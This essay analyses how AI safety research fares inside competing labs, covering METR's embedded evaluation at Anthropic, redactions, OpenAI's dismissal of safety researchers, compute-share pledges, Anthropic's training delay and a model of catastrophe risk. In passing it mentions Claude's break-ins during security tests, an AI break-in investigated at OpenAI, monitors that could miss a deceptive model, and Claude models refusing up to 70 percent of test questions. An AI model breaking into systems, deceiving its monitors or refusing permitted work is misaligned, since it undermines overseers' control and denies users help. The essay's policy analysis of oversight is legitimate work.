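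Anthropic has given a six-person METR team company equipment and space to work in its offices (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). The team can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The company can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

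This is a clear improvement on the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report on its risks, and Anthropic could have blocked the review entirely. Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted it, but the review was mild, so this does not show that the company would allow a damaging one.

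### What METR could and could not tell the public

METR had begun a larger study, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a month before Amodei made his commitment. The study ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. Brinsa adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

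METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, a combined score on many benchmarks, was rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but was very unsure.

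METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so most readers cannot check METR's reasoning. METR was allowed to disclose that it had seen such evidence and to list much of it in general terms, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

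Even so, the access let METR catch an omission that the public could not have seen. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

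METR has also made more serious criticisms. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

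Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks, of how the company divided its computing power between capability and safety work, halfway through the assessment and before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the episode shows that it could still decide which parts of its business METR would examine.

### How far the bank comparison holds

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, and that it lacks a bank supervisor's independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some lab employees also work. SE Gyges thinks such conflicts would probably force METR to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some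 politically minded critics attack evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

METR takes some precautions against conflicts of interest. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). When Anthropic offered a job to a member of the team assessing it, that person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed.

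Outside investigators face a subtler pressure because, unlike bank supervisors, they need to be invited back. METR writes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. During the OpenAI investigation, it worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next accident. METR stands by its conclusions but says this worry affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

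The comparison with banks fails most clearly on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's promise. Amodei moved towards the critics on this point in November, when he proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. A law could protect an evaluator who reported bad news and could force reluctant labs to take part, but it would not by itself supply enough people. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people for one question at one company, and a regulator would have to examine many questions at many companies.

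### Checking research and doing it

Embedded evaluators mostly check a company's claims about its own models. An organisation that took over safety research would have to find new problems and invent ways to fix them. The two jobs overlap, because evaluators sometimes make discoveries, as METR did at OpenAI, but they require different access. An evaluator judging whether Anthropic's risk report is sound needs the evidence behind it. Developing a safer training method for Claude requires permission to retrain the model, many chips, and help from the engineers who run the training.

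Cotra thinks discussion of outside evaluators focuses too much on checking labs' claims. A lab's claims about losing control of its models are usually too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and no lab makes public claims that cover all the important questions. She wants outsiders to do more science of their own by forming hypotheses about the risk, devising ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

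Publication matters more for research than for an audit. An auditor can see secret evidence and still give the public a useful verdict, but other scientists can't build on a secret experiment. Cotra argues that open evidence also lets people judge whether an evaluator did a good job, which makes it harder for a lab to choose a friendly one. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in the EconoTimes story that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

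Cost is another obstacle. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 in free API credits in six days at OpenAI, eight times the largest safety grant that Thinking Machines offers. OpenAI also raised their rate limit on its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An outside institute would need a very large budget to buy this kind of access, or would have to depend on the lab's goodwill to get it free.

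So far, labs have helped outsiders check their safety research much more than replace it. None of METR's assessments at Anthropic or OpenAI involved outsiders redesigning how the company trains its models, though outsiders might be able to do so. Anthropic's agents have improved a model's behaviour by retraining it on about 2,000 examples. An embedded researcher could perhaps run such an experiment on the lab's own computers, but the lab would have to offer a kind of access that evaluators have not been using.

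### Help from rival labs

Rival labs already have the chips and expertise that an institute would have to buy. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results. On OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made more mistakes. Each company could see how its rival's models balanced caution and usefulness on questions the rival had not designed.

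The exchange did not require either company to reveal its parameters or training methods. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists more ambitious kinds of cooperation, including reporting accidents to one another, sharing alignment methods, pooling computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause if models cross a danger threshold.

Some cooperation goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell whether it has prevented any accidents.

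Competition law limits how far rivals can cooperate. Felstead examines the risks that regulators will see an agreement as restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up a market, or sharing sensitive commercial information. Testing a competitor's public model seems fairly safe legally, but a joint pause in development looks more like an agreement to restrict output. Regulators might also ask whether labs had divided a market if, for example, Anthropic agreed to do safety research while OpenAI built the frontier models.

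Until 2024, the American competition agencies had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. Felstead argues that the fear of an investigation can deter labs even from cooperation that the law allows. He wants Congress or the regulators to set out what is permitted, using existing rules on joint research as a model. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024.

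Cotra writes that labs find it socially as well as legally hard to share detailed information in private, and that an attempt to set up a programme for doing so proved very difficult. Lab researchers therefore learn about rivals' safety methods mainly from public papers and reports, which often lack the practical detail they need. An independent evaluator could help by publishing what works. METR is well placed to do this, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. But each lab would have to let METR describe its methods to the other three.

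### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can do so. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an open letter a week later, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information.

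*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

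OpenAI says an investigation found that the safety team members it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared or which policies they had broken. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also defended its decision in an internal memo.

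Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company that admits evaluators still has secrets to protect, and it can reasonably dismiss employees who give them away. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI invited investigators in and then punished a researcher over how he dealt with them. The letter said OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. Such fear would harm outside investigations even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who aren't sure what the rules allow will probably say less. The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent monitors work inside the company.

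Labs could reduce the danger by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and letting someone other than their managers settle disputes about it. That would protect honest employees and make it easier for a lab to show that someone had broken the rules.

### Security and trade secrets

Every outsider with access gives thieves another person to target. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems that year. In March, someone stole a key to its account for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near misses and spent more on security. A small non-profit may find it hard to protect secrets that foreign intelligence services want.

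The security risk depends greatly on what outsiders receive. If a lab sends them a copy of a model's parameters, a thief who breaks into their systems can take the whole model. If they work in the lab's offices on its equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, the model stays on the lab's systems. API access reveals even less, though anyone who collects enough answers can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Security is therefore a strong reason to refuse copies of a frontier model, but a much weaker reason to refuse visits, tests or supervised experiments.

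Trade secrets are mostly a reason to limit what outsiders publish. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial interest in removing such information, but people who fear a faster race also have reason to take this concern seriously, since a detailed account of how a lab speeds up its research could help every rival do the same. For similar reasons, OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others, so readers lost less information than they did in the Anthropic assessment.

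But the lab decides what to redact, and it can use the same reason to hide something embarrassing. Anthropic and OpenAI let METR say whether redactions had affected its important conclusions, which makes abuse easier to notice but doesn't reveal what the lab removed. A regulator or a second evaluator could review the full text and reject redactions that protect only the company's reputation. Showing them the full text would be much less risky than publishing it.

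Fine-tuning raises the hardest security problem, because outsiders who retrain a model can remove its safeguards, and the records of their experiments may reveal how the lab trains it. The lab can have outsiders work on its own computers and monitor what they do. But researchers who need the lab's permission to run each experiment and its approval to publish each result have little more freedom than its employees.

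## Whether safety keeps its share inside a competing company

Outsiders who need a lab's permission for every experiment cannot take over most of its safety research, so much of that research depends on how the lab treats its own staff. Safety work can lose out inside the lab even if nobody is hostile to it, because other kinds of success are easier to see.

### Rewards for work that is hard to measure

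In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees who have several tasks. An employer can reward only the results it observes. If the results of one task are easier to count than those of another, a strong reward for the first discourages work on the second, because both take the same person's time. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores, so they teach what the test covers and spend less time encouraging curiosity.

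A lab can often measure capability research within days, by a higher benchmark score or a cheaper training run. A safety researcher may spend months showing that a monitoring method would miss a deceptive model, and the company's products look no different afterwards. Suppose an hour of either kind of work produces one result, and the results are equally valuable. The company pays $100 for each result it notices, and it notices every capability result but only one in four safety results. An hour of capability work then earns $100 and an hour of safety work earns $25 on average, so a researcher who cared only about money would do no safety work.

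The outcome is less extreme if each extra hour on a task achieves less than the one before. Suppose a researcher's output on each task grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. The company would want a 40-hour week split evenly, but the researcher earns most by splitting it 16 to 1 (the square of the fourfold difference in pay), which leaves about two hours and twenty minutes for safety. Safety output falls to about a third of what the even split would produce.

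The company could pay four times as much for each safety result it notices. That would balance the average rewards, but it would also encourage researchers to produce whatever gets noticed, such as gains on a safety benchmark that mostly tracks general ability. The company could instead pay everyone a flat salary, but it would lose the benefit of rewarding capability work. Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to separate the jobs. Some employees do only easily measured work and earn strong rewards for it, while others do only work that is hard to measure and receive a salary. The salaried employees then have no better-paid task to switch to.

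This is an argument for separate jobs, which a lab can create without giving any work to another organisation. But the lab is in the same position as the researcher. Customers and investors can see gains in capability much more easily than gains in safety. Executives who respond to them will be tempted to take chips and engineers from the safety team, however they pay its members. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, companies race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

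Many safety researchers and some executives care about more than pay, so the theory predicts which way a competing company will drift but not how far.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

OpenAI tried to protect safety research from this pressure. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to align systems much more intelligent than people. Gan recounts that the company pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

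OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year later, after both leaders had left. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Competition for chips may not be the whole explanation. Sutskever had also joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November, which would have left the team in a weak position whatever its budget.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, safety's share would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023 and none of what the company acquired later. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every six months, for example, the promised amount would have been 5 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after two. To protect safety's share, a company has to promise a percentage of its total compute as that total grows.

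### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to pause if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough. The third version, from 2026, drops the commitment to slow down or stop alone in that situation. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included this change among nine complaints about the company, published in October and reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin also objects that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding rules on using models internally.

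Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility, and Bowman's warning that a strict rule could force a clearly unwarranted pause partly supports him. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when a company would rather continue. Without such a promise, the decision is left to executives of the company that would lose most by stopping.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, most with target dates. The company hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function", making departments cooperate on work they might otherwise postpone. This is a sensible answer to the measurement problem, because a missed deadline is easier to notice than a neglected line of research.

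The goals are "subject to change", and the roadmap's log records some changes. By May 2026, Anthropic had chosen two ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, as planned. It then decided not to set another dated goal on data, saying that internal processes would supply enough pressure. It also postponed the first phase of the security projects from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could make many ordinary security improvements first. These reasons are plausible, and outsiders know about the changes only because Anthropic recorded them. Even so, a company that can move its own deadlines is under less pressure to meet them than one that answers to somebody else.

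### The delayed training run

In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down, although its policy no longer required it to do so alone. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its parameters from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

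The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to safety-related projects, including work on alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). These are the people capability research can least easily spare. Without knowing how many stayed behind, though, we can't tell what share of the staff moved.

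Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In early December, the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by 93 days, so six weeks is a little under half of that gap. The delay applies only to the next generation, and customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models.

Anthropic's November delay followed earlier pauses. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months. In September, Fortune (2026) described recent training pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which some people in the industry attributed to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Roon, a commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed them but wanted the labs to act proactively next time. The November delay is closer to being proactive.

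Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion. The share price rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, though new shareholders might have been expected to object. Perhaps investors thought that the delay would reassure customers and regulators, or that it would cost very little. Either way, a public delay is an unusually visible safety decision, so the rise in share price is weak evidence of how investors would treat a year of low-profile research on deception by AI models.

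The delay and the transfer are better evidence for combined labs than any promise, because Anthropic had already acted when it announced them. But they have to be weighed against the pace of the company's other work. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Chan and Huamani note that Amodei called for slower progress while METR was still collecting its data. At the faster rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in more than eleven. The delay therefore holds back more progress than it would have at the old rate, but the company could also make up for it sooner.

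### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on reinforcement learning for models that operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh left in late summer 2026, partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) tries to explain how a company full of well-meaning people could end up making AI more dangerous.

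The letter accepts that Anthropic's founders sincerely thought the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh still believes the company selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But employees who believe Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. A compromise on safety then looks responsible if it stops a less careful company from taking the lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

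Zarkesh sees this reasoning in how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first, the company was unsure whether to do capability research at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually, by Zarkesh's account, people there saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. The letter cites the abandoned promise to pause as one concession to competition, and Anthropic's reversal of its decision to end "zero data retention" as another. Under that arrangement, Anthropic keeps no record of what a business customer does with its models.

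If Anthropic is at the frontier because it doesn't trust others to lead, it has an incentive to keep distrusting them. Zarkesh thinks this applies especially to Altman and OpenAI. The more charitably Anthropic's staff judge OpenAI, the harder it becomes for them to defend their own contribution to the race. Zarkesh describes being deeply unsettled as competitors came to share Anthropic's worries, and wondering whether work done with pride had done harm. Zarkesh did not recognise the extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving the company, having been surrounded there by intelligent people with the same biases.

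The letter's main example is a safety move by OpenAI. In November, OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and are among a lab's most closely guarded figures. Labs might use this measure to agree on a pace. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, but admits that OpenAI may favour the measure because it suits its competitive position. Loss is also only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. Zarkesh worries that, because every possible measure is open to reasonable objections, Anthropic could reject each proposal for a good reason without being able to tell whether it was acting for safety or to protect its own lead.

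Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, work on regulation, embedded evaluators, delayed training run and transfer of staff, but concludes in the letter that the company's net effect is hard to justify. Zarkesh blames Anthropic for pushing the frontier, helping China through distillation, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and making cooperation harder with its hawkish attitude.

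This mechanism differs from the one Holmström and Milgrom described, and their remedies would not fix it. Paying everyone a flat salary would not change the behavior of people who want their company ahead for the good of the world. A separate safety team inside the lab would not help either if its members share that belief. An outside institute would be less exposed because it has no lead to protect, though it could also come to overrate its own importance.

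The letter is one person's account, and its central claim is hard to test. Anthropic's staff might distrust OpenAI because of motivated reasoning or because of things OpenAI has done, such as dissolving the superalignment team. People who leave also have reasons to think badly of the place they left. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned early in 2026 with a letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions, but Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found it short on specifics. Anthropic's own words give Zarkesh some support. According to Calvin, the company responded to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, by saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Someone who believes that will find it very hard to accept second place for the sake of safety.

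### Amodei's defence of the record

Amodei had answered similar criticism a month earlier in a public reply to Calvin. He agreed that three of the nine items "could have been handled better": the comment about second place, a letter to Congress that played down Claude's break-ins during security tests, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He regarded four more as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's growing part in that research. The remaining two were the changes to the scaling policy.

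He then listed decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal commercially. The company supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It has strict safeguards against biological weapons, which it says have blocked possible attempts to misuse its models. It also delayed the release of its Mythos model, clashed with the US Department of War, supported limits on chip exports and refused to sell to companies based in China. He thinks these decisions far outweigh Calvin's list.

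Amodei replied that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. This is a better answer to Calvin than to Zarkesh, who accepts that a leading position has value and asks what Anthropic would give it up for. The November delay partly answers Zarkesh's question, since Anthropic gave up six weeks of a lead that Amodei measures in months.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices for the items on Amodei's list, but thinks that legitimate considerations other than safety forced its decision in several cases. He concludes that Anthropic looks good to anyone who thinks competence and care will be enough to make AI safe, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

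Comparing the lengths of the two lists cannot settle the dispute. Limits on chip exports may have lost Anthropic some goodwill, but they also hurt its Chinese competitors. A strict biological filter is better evidence of restraint because it drives away customers and brings no obvious advantage over rivals. Neither list shows whether safety research gets a larger or smaller share of the company's resources than it did a year ago.

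### What the compute figures can show

The only public figure for safety's share of research compute is Anthropic's 6 percent, which covers a single week in July and so cannot show whether the share is rising or falling. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and the company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". METR planned to examine the division between capability and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment. Anthropic expects its figures to change if labs agree on a slower pace.

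A small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small safety effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the same figures, includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. A theorist may need almost none, and a team studying small models may need only a few chips.

People's attention can be scarcer than compute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for closer inspection and sends about 50 of the most serious to human reviewers. More chips for the monitoring software would not give those reviewers more time. Checking whether safety is keeping its share would therefore require figures for staff as well as chips, published regularly and under fixed definitions.

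### Gan's model of a larger safety share

Whether a larger share would help depends on how much the extra compute would improve safety. Li Gan's model from autumn 2026 examines this under one set of assumptions. It follows a single lab for 18 months, from when AI can automate software engineering until it surpasses the best human experts in every field. The lab's compute doubles every six months. At "full speed", the lab gives half of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

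The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of this risk builds up each month that a dangerous model is in use, and part comes with each step up in capability. Safety research accumulates as knowledge, S, which reduces both parts:

monthly hazard = (risk from having the model + risk from advancing it) × e<sup>−S</sup>

Safety knowledge therefore protects against everything that comes later. Half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for instance from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up overall learning by only about a fifth.

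Gan lets a regulator take compute from customers, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, which equals about two months of service. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share, and every new ability arrives on its original date.

| How the lab divides its compute | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
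| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| A constant, larger safety share | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change of share during the period | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Shares set separately for twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The remainder | 51.0% |

Safety research works best when done early. Knowledge gained at the start protects against almost all of the later risk, and customers lose less because the lab then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage plan cuts it to 14 percent. In both cases the plan reduces the total hazard over the period by a little under half, but the resulting chance of catastrophe depends on the starting probability.

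Gan also asks when a lab should take compute from capability research instead. Halving that research's share would delay the end of the period by only about four months, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing. With the budget used here, slowing capability research is the more efficient way to reduce risk if that research uses more than about 64 percent of the lab's compute. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more includes free users and some safety work, so it is only loosely comparable to the 64 percent threshold, but Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

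These probabilities all rest on judgement rather than measurement. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce that figure to 40 percent, another of the group's judgements. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe is 98 percent at full speed and still 97 percent with about three times as much compute for safety. The estimate is also much worse if the danger continues after the 18 months, which the main version rules out.

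The assumption in Gan's model that matters most for a competing company is that the lab obeys the regulator. The lab has no aims of its own, and the regulator can see and enforce how it divides its compute. Rivals only limit how long the lab may delay, and Gan leaves competition between labs to a companion paper. The model can therefore suggest what a protected share might be worth, but not whether a company would protect it.

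### Minimum shares

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes that the government require each frontier company to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Paying customers received at most about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026, so the company would have to shift a large part of its compute from other uses to serving customers.

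Because safety and capability research overlap, a regulator would struggle to decide what counts towards the safety minimum. The proposal therefore uses publication as the test. A company could still use the safety allocation to improve its models, but it would pay for all the compute and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mainly confirm that the code and results were public.

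If a company has to publish everything, it may keep its latest code and methods out of the safety experiments, and the findings may then not apply to its best models. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions while making sure that any gain in capability became public. It would also start with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if a company spent it all on capabilities, and raise it to around 25 percent once the system worked. Gan's results favour the opposite order, with the most safety research at the start, but Gan assumes a regulator that already knows how to enforce the rule.

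The rule for customers has loopholes too. A lab could pay another company to generate training data with its own model, which would look like serving a customer. The proposal would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It would rely on inspectors and whistleblowers to catch cheating, and employees are unlikely to come forward if they fear dismissal.

Some specialists would not fix the shares. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes letting automated AI research continue until it crosses a defined threshold of risk. Companies would then have an incentive to move chips and staff to serving customers or making the research safer. This avoids slowing work that may be harmless, but it requires measuring the risk reliably and in time. AI Futures Project admits that a constant share is crude too, because most of the extra time it gains comes early, when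 the models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

So far, no such rule binds the labs. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for them to monitor their models and have auditors check their controls. Gan points out that the accord reserves no compute for safety.

### Whether fixed shares would make separation unnecessary

A legal minimum would deal with one of the strongest reasons for moving safety research out of the labs. Executives could not take the safety team's chips when a rival released a better model, and complying would not put a company behind competitors that had to do the same. OpenAI's promise had neither advantage because it was voluntary, and the amount it covered would soon have been small relative to the growing company.

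But the minimum would fix only how much compute goes into safety research. The company would still choose the topics and who worked on them. It could use the whole allocation to make its products more reliable while ignoring accidents between different companies' agents. It could also meet a 25 percent minimum by having a few junior researchers run compute-heavy experiments while its best engineers stayed on capabilities. Publication would let outsiders notice this, though they would find it easier to count the papers than to judge whether they mattered. A regulator would therefore have the same problem measuring safety work that an employer has.

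A fixed share of compute would also not give safety researchers any authority. The superalignment team's leaders could not make OpenAI keep its promise of compute, and a team with a quarter of the chips would still work for the people who decide when to release a model. People who want separation because they think a company is a bad judge of its own products would still want independent evaluators with legal powers, whatever the company spent on safety.

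AI Futures Project's minimum could also fund safety work outside the company, because a company could meet it by donating compute to safety non-profits. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. The 5 percent starting level would be worth about $278 million a quarter, and 25 percent would be worth $1.39 billion, dozens of times the entire £27 million fund behind the UK's Alignment Project.

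With that much compute, outside groups could run experiments that only the labs can afford now. They would still need many more people and access to the labs' models. If they hired from the labs' safety teams, the labs would have fewer researchers able to put the results into practice.
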